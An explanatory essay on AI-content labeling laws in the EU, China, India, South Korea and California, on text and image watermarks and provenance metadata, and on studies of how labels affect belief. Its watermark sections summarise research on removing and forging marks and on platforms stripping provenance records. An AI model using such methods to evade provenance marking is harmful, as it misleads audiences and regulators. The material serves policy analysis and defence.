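# Should AI-generated content be labeled by law?

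## Who wants AI-generated content labeled, and what do the laws require?

Labeling laws for AI-generated content require companies, and in some countries private users, to disclose that software made or altered a text, image, recording or video. The European Union, China, India, South Korea and California have adopted such laws since 2024. Generated pictures and voices have become hard to tell from real ones, and the laws make the people who create or spread them responsible for telling the audience. Lawmakers, researchers and companies still disagree about whether labels work and whether governments may require them.

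An early example of the problem is a picture of Pope Francis in a long white puffer jacket, which spread across social media in late March 2023. A construction worker from the Chicago area had made it with Midjourney, an AI image generator, according to The Quint's *AI-Generated Images of Pope Francis Wearing Puffer Jacket Goes Viral as Real*. Hetzner (2023), in *What is Midjourney?*, attributed part of the picture's effect to the photorealism of the software's fifth version, which the company had released on 15 March. The pope's mangled hands were a sign that the picture was fake, but the writer who covered it for Poynter (2023) scrolled past without noticing them. Nearly half of the 240,000 people who answered an informal online poll by the science influencer Hank Green also fell for it. The respondents chose themselves, so the share is weak evidence about the public at large, but it does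 mean that a great many people believed the picture.

In January 2024, Pope Francis discussed deepfakes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Wisdom of the Heart*, his message for the Catholic Church's World Day of Social Communications. He described them as images that look plausible but are false, and added that he too had "been an object of this". He did not say which image he meant, but a Reuters report in Premier Christian News, *Pope Francis, victim of AI, warns against its 'perverse' dangers*, took him to mean the one of him in a puffer jacket. He asked, among other open questions, how to make clear whether an image or video is "portraying an event or simulating it", and how to trace sources that hide behind anonymity. He called for a binding international treaty on AI, while adding that regulation is "of itself, not sufficient", but he did not ask for labels.

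His successor, Pope Leo XIV, did in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, his message for the same occasion in January 2026. He wrote that AI-generated or AI-altered content is "to be clearly marked and distinguished from content created by humans". The sentence is in a paragraph about media and communication companies, just after he urges them to put accuracy ahead of engagement. In a separate paragraph about legislators, he wants regulation to curb misleading content but does not mention marking. He treats labeling as a professional duty of publishers, so citing him in support of a labeling law goes further than he did.

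In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 US adults, published as *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text. More than half had little or no confidence that they could. But Pew asked about being able to tell, which a respondent could want without wanting a labeling law.

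A law that requires AI-generated content to be marked may mean either a visible label or a machine-readable mark. A visible label is a notice that people can see or hear, such as a caption, an icon in the corner or a spoken sentence at the start of a podcast. A machine-readable mark is a signal that software can detect, even if people can't. It may be a watermark, which is a faint pattern that the generator adds to the pixels, sound or word choice, or provenance metadata, which is a digitally signed record attached to the file that describes how it was made and edited. Viewers learn nothing from a machine-readable mark until an app or platform reads it and displays the result, and countries' laws differ largely in who, if anyone, must do this.

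### The European Union

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, the company that develops a generative AI system and puts it on the market (the "provider") must add a machine-readable mark to the system's output. A person or organization that uses the system professionally (the "deployer") must add a visible label, but only to deepfakes and certain texts. Deployers cannot rely on the provider's mark because their audience cannot see it.

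The provider's duty covers synthetic audio, images, video and text. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible, according to the wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. The European Commission also excludes translations, source code and short outputs, according to the law firm Reed Smith. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can comply, and around 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

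Deployers must first determine whether their content is a deepfake, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), "existing" includes anything that could plausibly exist, so the definition covers a photorealistic portrait of an invented person but not a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. The maker's intentions do not matter. A company's lifelike avatar of its chief executive congratulating staff on a good year is a deepfake, even if it is harmless. If it is foreseeable that children or elderly people will see the content, it can count as a deepfake even if only they would be fooled.

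These guidelines are not legally binding. The Court of Justice of the EU has the final word on what the Act means, and it could reject a reading of "existing persons" that includes people who do not exist.

The Commission's line is easiest to see in advertising. A real car in front of an AI-generated background needs no label, as long as the advertisement is unlikely to mislead anyone about the car. An AI-generated picture that makes the product look more appealing or better made than it is does need one. The background is just as artificial as the improved product, but it doesn't give the buyer a false idea of what is on sale. The EU's visible label is therefore less a general notice of AI use than a warning about one kind of deception. An advertiser who retouches the same car by hand has no obligation under Article 50, though other consumer law may still apply.

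The rule for text is narrower. Deployers must label AI-generated or AI-altered text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission interprets that phrase broadly to include a newspaper's AI summary of an article about a town council decision and a weather service's storm warning on social media. The Commission does not include a fantasy novel or a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user.

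A large exemption lifts this duty if a human has reviewed the text and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and must at least check the facts. A spell-check or a cursory sign-off does not count, and the exemption lapses if an AI system substantially reworks the text after the editor has approved it. A newspaper that meets these conditions can therefore publish AI-written articles without telling its readers. That is defensible if the aim is to have somebody answer for errors, but it does little for readers who want to know whether a person wrote the piece, which is what Pew's respondents cared about.

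Satirical deepfakes get lighter treatment but are not exempt. When a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it, but in a way that does not spoil the work. If the audience could be unsure whether something is a joke, it is not "evidently" satirical and the ordinary rule applies. The Commission treats a piece that both informs and entertains as informative, so the ordinary rule applies to it too. A doctored picture of a politician in a scene plainly meant to mock his policies qualifies for the lighter rule, but a realistic AI video of Holocaust scenes on social media does not.

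If somebody in the EU made the picture of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket today, it would very likely meet the Act's definition of a deepfake, because it shows a real person in a photorealistic scene and many people believed it. But the Act places no duties on deployers who act in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, and the Commission's examples of such use include individuals who spread deepfakes on social media. The construction worker who made the picture would therefore not have to label it, though a fashion brand that generated and posted it would. Midjourney would have to add the machine-readable mark in both cases.

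Article 50 mostly doesn't cover platforms either. A hosting service or social network that only passes on other people's content is not a deployer. The Commission strongly encourages such companies to preserve marks and labels and to help people detect AI content, but they are not liable under the AI Act if they do neither. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent marking of deceptive images among the measures the very largest platforms may take against systemic risks. The picture that fooled so many people in 2023 could therefore circulate again without a label, and nobody would have broken the labeling rules.

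Fines for breaking Article 50's rules run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but a late amendment gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The rules are not retroactive. A deepfake made before August needs no label. For text, the rules apply based on the publication date, so an article that a deployer generated in July and published unreviewed in September needs a label.

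### China

China's law covers people and platforms that the EU's does not. The Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator) and three other agencies issued the Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content in March 2025, effective 1 September 2025. The measures place duties on companies that run AI generators, platforms that carry the content and private individuals who post it.

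The Measures call a visible label "explicit" and a machine-readable mark "implicit". Services whose output could mislead the public, such as chatbots, voice cloning and face swapping, must add an explicit label. A text must carry the label at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between, and a video must show it on the opening frame and near the player. Generators must also write an implicit label into the file's metadata, giving the provider's name or code and a reference number for the item. The Measures encourage watermarks but don't require them.

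Platforms then have to check what users upload, and the wording they show depends on how good the evidence is:

- If the metadata contains an implicit label, the platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated.
- If the metadata contains none but the user has declared the content as AI-made, the notice is that it may be AI-generated.
- If there is neither, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of generation, it marks the content as suspected.

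This is a sensible way to handle doubt in principle, because content without a mark can still be checked. But it also gives platforms a reason to guess, and they may label a genuine photograph as "suspected" AI-generated content.

Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it. If they don't, the platform must still look for traces of AI generation. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply others with the tools to do so.

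A provider may leave off the explicit label only if the user asks it to, the user agreement makes the user responsible for labeling, and the provider keeps a log for at least six months. The exception covers only the explicit label. A film studio, for example, can get an image without a visible label, but the authorities can still find out who requested it. This suggests that the Measures are meant to make content traceable as much as to protect viewers' trust.

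The Measures set no fines themselves and refer to the penalties in other laws. Enforcement has so far focused heavily on accounts and posts. In February 2026 the Cyberspace Administration announced action against more than 13,000 accounts and the removal of over half a million items in a drive against unlabeled AI content. These figures cannot show how well the system works without an estimate of how much unlabeled content stayed up.

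### India, South Korea and California

These three laws all start with requirements for companies that offer AI tools. They differ widely in what viewers see and in the penalties companies face for ignoring them.

| Law | Who must act | What it covers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, IT Rules as amended in February 2026 | Services that offer generation tools; large social media platforms | Realistic synthetic audio, images and video | Loss of legal immunity for users' content |
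| South Korea, AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Companies that offer generative AI products or services | Generated output, with a stricter duty for deepfakes | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period of at least a year |
| California, AI Transparency Act, with a start date of August 2026 | Generators with over a million monthly users; large platforms from 2027 | Images, video and audio, but no text | $5,000 per violation, with each day a new violation |

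In October 2025, India's government proposed requiring labels to cover at least a tenth of an image's surface or the first tenth of an audio clip's running time. The final rules require only that the label be prominent. They are limited to audio and visual material and exempt routine editing done in good faith. Large platforms must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label synthetic content. These duties are closer to China's approach than to the EU's. A platform that fails to meet them can become liable for what its users post, which could hurt it more than a fine.

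South Korea's maximum fine is roughly $20,000, a negligible sum for a large AI company. The law requires labels from businesses that supply AI products or services, but not from people who only use them, for example to make a picture. As in the EU, the label on an artistic work may take a form that does not interfere with enjoying it.

California relies most on machine-readable marks. A covered company must embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio that its system generates, and offer the public a free tool for detecting it. The company must also give users the option of including a visible label. In October 2025 the state postponed the law's start from January to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply in the EU, and added duties for other companies. From January 2027 large platforms must check the content they distribute for provenance data and let users see what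 they find. From 2028 makers of cameras and phones must ensure that new devices can embed such data in genuine recordings.

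## Can AI-generated content be marked reliably?

The laws in the EU, China and California all depend on machine-readable marks, so they work only if a mark stays with the content and software can find it later. Text is the hardest to mark reliably. A passage pasted into an email has no file to carry metadata, so any mark has to be in the choice of words.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a sampling program draws one at random in line with those probabilities. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, built a watermark into that draw. With a secret key, it works like this:

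1. The sampling program combines the key with the previous token to produce a number that looks random.
2. It uses this number to split the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens. A different previous token gives a different split.
3. It raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount, then draws the next token as usual.
4. Later, a detector with the same key rebuilds the split at each position in a text and counts the green tokens.

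The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. Step 3 has more effect when several words are about equally likely. A typical boost from the paper shifts two equally likely words, one green and one red, to about 88% and 12%. A red word that started at 99.9% stays above 99%. The watermark therefore barely affects pairs like "Barack Obama", where the second word nearly always follows the first.

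A person who writes without the key hits green words only by luck. Suppose that half of all words are green, and treat each word as one token. A human text of 200 words should then contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(200/4) = √50, or about 7. The detector's score, z, is the number of standard deviations by which a text exceeds the expected count:

z = (green words − half of all words) / √(all words / 4)

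If 130 of 200 words are green, z is 30/√50 ≈ 4.2, and about 1 in 90,000 human texts would score that high by chance. If 13 of 20 words are green, the share is still 65%, but z is only 3/√5 ≈ 1.3. Roughly one in ten human texts would score that high by chance, so the score doesn't prove that a text is marked.

A watermark detector produces more false positives as it checks more texts. A teacher who checks thirty essays can take a z-score of 4.2 seriously, but a platform that applied the same threshold to 100 million human-written texts would get about 1,100 false positives. The platform could raise the threshold, but it would then miss more watermarked texts, especially short ones.

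Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of watermarked passages at a threshold of 4, in a test on about 500 passages of 200 tokens from a small model. Most of the misses were predictable text, such as near-copies of human writing that the model had memorized. Repetitive human writing can be wrongly flagged as watermarked, because a simple detector counts a green phrase again each time it recurs. They preferred to fix this by counting each phrase only once.

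Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in 2024, works on a related principle and is now in commercial use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a version of it and explains the method in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). After "The weather today was cold and…", a model might continue with "overcast" or "grey", and normally a random number determines the choice. With the watermark, the key and the preceding few words determine it instead. Neither word becomes more common overall, but someone with the key can check whether a long run of word choices fits it. Google tested SynthID-Text on part of its Gemini chatbot's live traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' ratings of responses with and without the watermark.

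The watermark has the same weaknesses as the 2023 design. Anthropic lists short passages, facts with only one right wording, most computer code, and human text that Claude has only proofread. A positive result also can't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A translation by Claude carries the watermark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word of the translation.

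Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company watermarks its text. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to confirm Claude's watermark without the key, using only prompts and responses. An existing test, run in ten configurations, found no sign of a watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says it watermarks. A redesigned test found a pattern in Fable's output that was absent from two Claude models presumed to be unmarked. The formal result was still inconclusive, because Fable refused 44% of the requests, and unevenly, which broke a condition Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unmarked open model could also produce a pattern of that size. But when Anthropic later marked the two comparison models, one of them developed the same pattern, which makes a real watermark the more likely explanation. A regulator who wants a firm answer needs the company's key or its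 detector.

### Can people remove or forge a watermark?

Casual editing is unlikely to remove the watermark from a long text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that someone would have to change roughly a quarter of the tokens in a long passage to bring it below the detection threshold. Anthropic likewise expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, and adds that it is arguable whether a fully rewritten text is still AI-generated. That is a fair point only if a person, rather than software, did the rewriting.

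In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that "strong" watermarking is impossible under certain assumptions. A watermark is strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without badly damaging the output's quality. The proof assumes that the attacker can tell whether an output is still a good response to the prompt, and can get from one good response to the others through small changes that preserve quality. The researchers also removed the watermarks of several published schemes for text and images, with only minor loss of quality.

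The second assumption is doubtful when there are few good answers, as with a line of code that must be exact, but those cases leave little room for a watermark anyway. The first assumption becomes easier to meet as models improve, as Zhang and colleagues expected.

Cryptographers have responded with watermarks built on pseudorandom codes, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn introduced in 2024. These adapt error-correcting codes, which let a scratched disc still play. Under standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently tell marked output from unmarked output, and the detector still works after random errors in a fixed share of the text. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because Christ and Gunn guarantee only that the watermark survives limited damage, whereas Zhang and colleagues allow any change that preserves the text's quality. The two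 sides mostly disagree about which attackers matter. The theorem undermines a law meant to stop a propaganda agency, but not one meant to catch students and careless publishers.

Forgery may be the more serious problem for trust, because a forged watermark could make a person's writing look AI-generated. Nikola Jovanović and colleagues showed in 2024 that outsiders could imitate the watermarks of several published text schemes without the key. A detector's result is therefore poor evidence against an individual unless other evidence supports it.

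Images and video offer more room for a signal than text does. Google's *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes a watermark that a separate program adds to the finished picture, so it works with any generator. According to a survey of detectors by the EBU (2026), an association of European broadcasters, heavy compression or extensive editing can defeat SynthID, and people already circulate tools that they claim remove it. Meta has its own watermark, but in July 2026 Reuters found that Meta's detector missed some of the company's own AI images after they were cropped. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. People often crop pictures online, so the detector can miss AI images even when nobody is trying to evade it.

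### Open-weight models and unwilling companies

All of these methods require the cooperation of whoever runs the model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can put the watermark in the sampling program, which it controls. Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed theirs for such proprietary models. Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model consists of, and anyone who downloads them can run them with a sampling program that has no marking step. Researchers have trained watermarks into the weights themselves, but further training can gradually remove them. A legal duty on the original developer doesn't bind other people who run the model on their own computers.

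Some companies may not want to mark their output, or may do so only partially. In August 2026, City AM expected Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to take a different approach from its rivals (Koopman, 2026, *ChatGPT might follow Claude's watermark pledge*). By November, its developer xAI had changed course and announced invisible watermarks in Grok's text for business and developer access worldwide from 7 November, citing the EU's AI Act, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *xAI为Grok生成的文本添加隐形水印，响应欧盟AI法案* (2026). A customer's team administrator can switch the watermark off for any model.

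The same article quotes Andrew Curran, who follows AI governance, as saying that only ChatGPT in North America still lacked a text watermark. He must have meant only the big commercial chatbots. The EU's law evidently changed what those companies do, even outside Europe. But an unmarked text may still have come from an open-weight model, an older model, or a customer who turned the watermark off, so the absence of a mark is no evidence that a person wrote it.

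### Signed records and the platforms that lose them

Provenance metadata records a file's origin and history instead of inferring its origin statistically. The main standard, C2PA, is named after the industry group that oversees it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and appears to users as Content Credentials. A camera, editing program or AI generator that supports the standard records what it did to a file, computes a digital fingerprint of the content, and signs both with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can then check the signature. When a supporting program edits the file later, it adds a new signed entry to the history. If someone alters the content without adding such an entry, the fingerprint no longer matches.

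The signature on such a record exposes changes but cannot stop anyone from removing the record, so companies overstate the protection when they call these records tamperproof. Taking a screenshot removes the record, and saving the file in another format can too. Social networks routinely re-encode uploads, which removes the record unless the network deliberately preserves it.

In October 2025, Washington Post reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, checked that it carried Content Credentials naming OpenAI, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). All eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a description that viewers had to click to open, and its wording, "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI. One clip is not enough to estimate a failure rate, but chance is unlikely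 to explain why all eight did so. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which together own four of the eight platforms, all sit on the steering committee of the coalition behind Content Credentials.

Indicator, a publication about online deception, ran a larger test that same month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labeled only videos from its own generator, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own tools.

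*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports somewhat better results from Indicator's second round of tests, in March 2026. The testers used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67% of those they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved. Content in both rounds came from well-known generators, so it should have been comparatively easy to label. Platforms presumably do worse with content from people who want to deceive.

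In *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), the IPTC, a standards body for the news media, traced some of the March failures to platforms reading metadata in incompatible ways. Meta's generator wrote a standard tag that Instagram recognized in some images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Google and OpenAI both used C2PA, yet Pinterest picked up only OpenAI's version. Engineers at a handful of companies could fix these problems, which makes them less discouraging than the theorem about watermarks but also harder to excuse.

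### Meta's "Made with AI" label

Even when a mark survives, the label based on it can mislead. Meta announced in early 2024 that it would identify AI images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, partly by reading standard metadata, and introduced a "Made with AI" label that spring. Photographers soon found the label on real photographs, including a picture of a basketball game by Pete Souza, a former White House photographer. Others got it after using an editing tool with AI features to remove a speck or a small object.

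The metadata in such cases could be accurate, because software with AI features had been used on the file. But Meta labeled the pictures as made by AI. In July 2024 the company acknowledged that the label did not match people's expectations and changed it to "AI info", which users can click for an explanation. That September it moved the label into a menu when AI tools had only edited the content. The new wording no longer implies that photographers faked their work, but it gives viewers much less information at a glance.

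Better detection would not have solved this, because somebody still has to decide how much AI involvement should require a visible label. Phones and editing programs now apply AI by default, so there is no obvious place to draw the line. The EU's optional icons at least distinguish "AI generated" from "AI modified".

### The EU Code of Practice

Because each technique has weaknesses, the EU asks for several at once in its voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026. Garina (2026) explains in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that no single technique can currently meet the AI Act's requirement that marks be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable.

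According to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), providers who sign must therefore use both signed, time-stamped metadata and an invisible watermark for images, audio and video. The watermark may survive an upload that strips the metadata, and the metadata, when intact, gives details that a watermark has no room for. The two fail for different reasons, so together they should be more reliable than either alone, but they don't help identify content from generators that apply neither.

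Plain text gets only one layer of marking because it cannot carry metadata. The law firm Freshfields reports in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) that signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens but may leave shorter text unmarked. The threshold makes statistical sense because the green-word count starts to become reliable at about 200 tokens. Many social media posts and product reviews are shorter than that, so they need no mark.

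Providers must also offer a detector, in principle free of charge. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users a reasonable fee, but regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers always get free access. Early results are poor. *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, by Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS, examined thirteen large providers in August 2026, just after the EU and Californian rules took effect. Seven had no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognized all the test images from its own company's generator. Some of the thirteen had until December to comply with the EU's rules, though California's already applied.

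The test left out Anthropic because the company does not generate photorealistic images. Anthropic offers a public checker for files. According to its support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, its text detector is still in private preview, open to selected businesses and to groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers. Ordinary readers therefore cannot yet use it to check whether Claude wrote an article.

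Most of these detectors recognize only their own company's marks. A fact-checker with a picture of unknown origin has to try Google's, then OpenAI's, then Meta's, and learns little if all of them come back negative. The Code requires signatories to make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027. They may route queries through a common interface, embed a public signal that identifies the right detector, share one detector run by a consortium, or use another method that is equally good. Interoperability could help users more than a modest gain in any one watermark's strength. But there are still no common benchmarks, as Garina points out, so companies will at first judge their marks largely by their own tests.

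According to the European Commission's list, 266 organizations had signed by 18 November 2026. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 signed the section for deployers. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, Apple, Adobe, ByteDance, ElevenLabs, Midjourney and xAI (the company behind Grok) are missing, as are the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, which publish open-weight models.

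Companies missing from the list may still mark their content. Adobe helped found C2PA, Grok's text now has a watermark, and Google names Apple and ElevenLabs among its SynthID partners. The AI Act binds companies that serve the EU whether or not they sign. Those that don't sign must show regulators by other means that their marking is good enough.

Google and Meta, two of the largest signatories, had misgivings. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2026), Massin, Google's head of EU government affairs, warned that adding regulatory complexity while the technology is still changing could hurt European competitiveness, and that "overlapping AI labels and legal disclosures" could confuse the public. Four days later, Reinisch (2026) made much the same complaint for Meta in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. Both companies would rather build on shared technical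 standards such as C2PA. OpenAI was more positive and announced its support the day after publication.

The companies have a reasonable case for shared standards. A law that prescribed one watermark in detail could lock in a technique that researchers break a year later, and if every country demanded its own format, there would be more of the incompatibilities that the IPTC found. The case for letting companies decide whether to adopt the standards is much weaker. C2PA had existed for more than four years when the Post ran its test, and members of its own steering committee were discarding the records. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law and so has a stake, told Indicator that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously", and the audit numbers give his view some support.

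Lawmakers can require that marks survive and that people can read them, and let engineers choose the technique. The Code's four routes to interoperability come close to this. But the Code covers the companies that generate and publish content, and Article 50 places no matching duty on the platforms that strip the marks. California is due to require large platforms to check for provenance data and show it to users from January 2027, which addresses the stripping of marks more directly than anything in the Code.

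## Do labels help people tell what is true?

An AI label shows where content came from, not whether it is true. A weather service's storm warning can be accurate even if a model wrote it. A real photograph of a flood becomes misinformation when someone posts it with the wrong year and country, but it would not get an AI label. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) points out that lawmakers expect labels to reduce misinformation, but users learn only whether AI made an image.

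A label helps people judge truth only if it widens the gap between their belief in true claims and their belief in false ones. If it lowers both equally, people become more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart.

People do need help recognizing AI-generated content. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British experiment in which 21.6% of participants picked out the one deepfake among five videos, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

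### Effects on belief

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed each of 7,579 Americans one social media post with an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading. The post appeared with or without a label, and participants later rated how much they believed its claim. An "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 44th. A "Manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27, to about the 39th. In a second experiment, a label stating that the image was made by AI and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34.

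Every image in these experiments was misleading, so any drop in belief counted as an improvement. The experiments therefore could not measure how the same label affects belief in true posts.

In the first experiment of *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) asked 1,976 Americans to rate 16 headlines for accuracy or for how willing they would be to share them. Half of the headlines were true, and ChatGPT had written half. Labeling a headline as AI-generated lowered its ratings by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for labeling it "False". The AI label lowered ratings by about the same amount for true and false headlines, and it also lowered ratings for human-written headlines that were mislabeled as AI-generated.

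A second experiment, with about 3,000 Americans and Britons, suggests why. Some participants read that "AI-generated" meant AI had polished the style of a journalist's article, or that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources, and the label had no significant effect on their ratings. Others read that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, and their ratings fell about as much as those of people who saw the label without an explanation. People evidently take a bare label to mean full automation. Photographers complained about this misunderstanding when Meta labeled their retouched pictures "Made with AI".

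Höltervennhoff and colleagues ran the most complete test for images. They had 1,354 participants judge news posts that paired true or false claims with AI-made or human-made images. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images, as lawmakers hope. But they also reduced belief in true claims with AI images and increased belief in false claims with human-made images.

The last result is the most troubling, because real photographs with false captions are an old and easy form of deception. Better detection of AI-generated images would not help, because such photographs are correctly left unlabeled. Viewers mistakenly treat the missing label as evidence that the caption is true.

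Most of these participants were paid volunteers from online panels. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) instead used a random sample of British adults, and it also reports lower perceived accuracy for an article with an AI label, with limited effects beyond that. However, according to The Debrief, a study in the *Journal of Science Communication* found that AI disclosure made false science posts more credible and correct ones less so. That would be worse than a uniform loss of trust, but it conflicts with several experiments in which false content lost credibility.

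Gilardi concluded in The Swiss Times' *People distrust AI-generated headlines* that it would make more sense to separate problematic from unproblematic content than AI from non-AI content. His data support the claim that this would be more effective, but it is harder to do because somebody has to establish that each item is false or misleading before labeling it, whereas software can read a watermark on millions of files without judging any of them.

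### Persuasion and deepfakes

Labels seem to have even less effect on persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested arguments that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote for four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Each of 1,601 Americans read one argument, attributed to an expert AI model, a human policy expert, or nobody. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Almost 95% of the participants who saw the AI label believed it, yet their opinions moved about as much as those of people who saw no label. The difference was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label is unlikely to have reduced the effect by more than about a fifth.

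This may not be a failure, because readers had little reason to discount the messages. A sound argument is equally sound whoever wrote it, and the researchers had corrected the factual errors by hand. They also chose policies that few people hold firm views on. A label might matter more for a false message or on a divisive subject.

Some earlier experiments did find that labels had an effect. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments labeled as AI-written less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as human-written. But readers can call an argument unpersuasive and still be swayed by it. Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions before and after reading, which is more relevant to a lawmaker worried about propaganda.

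Deepfakes are a clearer test, because a fabricated confession is no evidence of guilt. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a video in which a fictional local official appears to admit taking a bribe. In their second experiment, 32 of the 37 people who saw the deepfake without a warning thought him guilty because of what he said in it. Of the 34 who were warned that the video was a deepfake, 16 still did. In a control group that saw a version with the confession drowned out by noise, 5 of 48 did. The warning helped a good deal, but the deepfake still influenced many of the people who saw it.

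In the first experiment, 28 of the 52 people who accepted that the video was fake relied on it anyway, so disbelief in the warning does not explain the video's influence. The fictional setting might explain it, because the official does not exist and participants could reasonably assume that a story containing a confession is about a guilty man. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

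*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, reports two experiments with 1,250 Britons each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness accuse a politician. A warning that the video was probably fake reduced suspicion of the politician, but warned viewers still thought him guiltier than people who had only read about the accident. Even when a voiceover added that the witness had convictions for fraud, about half of the video's effect remained. The case was again fictional, so part of the doubt about the earlier study applies here too. But the warning appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds, and a small label in the corner of a phone screen would presumably do less.

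PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study in the United States and the Netherlands in which fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe deepfakes of politicians but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The damage may be temporary, since most of the ill feeling faded by itself within a week.

### What people infer from a missing label

Creators have a reason to leave labels off. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared the response to TikTok posts before and after the platform made disclosure mandatory, using about 1.1 million posts from 8,650 accounts. Engagement fell, with likes down 7% to 8% according to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*. The 2026 version of the paper, which reports eight experiments alongside the TikTok data, attributes the drop to viewers' weaker bond with the creator,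 partly because they assume the creator made less effort. It found no sign that doubts about quality were responsible.

Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports a similar result from two smaller experiments in 2026. Participants engaged less with identical Instagram content when it had an AI label, especially when the posts were emotional. Creators who disclose their use of AI therefore lose engagement they could keep by hiding it, and some AI content will go unlabeled even where the law requires a label.

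Viewers may then take unlabeled content to be real, an effect called implied authenticity. How wrong they would be depends on how much of the AI content carries a label. Suppose that 20 of every 100 images in a feed are AI-made and that the platform never labels a genuine one by mistake:

| Share of AI images with a label | Unlabeled images | AI-made images among them | AI-made share of unlabeled images |
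|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 30% | 94 | 14 | 15% |
| 90% | 82 | 2 | 2.4% |

If platforms label 90% of AI-made images, a missing label is good evidence that an image is not AI-made. A missing label is nearly useless when they label only 30%, and a viewer who relies on it will be wrong about one time in seven. Real platforms are closer to 30%. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) found platform labels on only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified on sensitive subjects such as war and politics.

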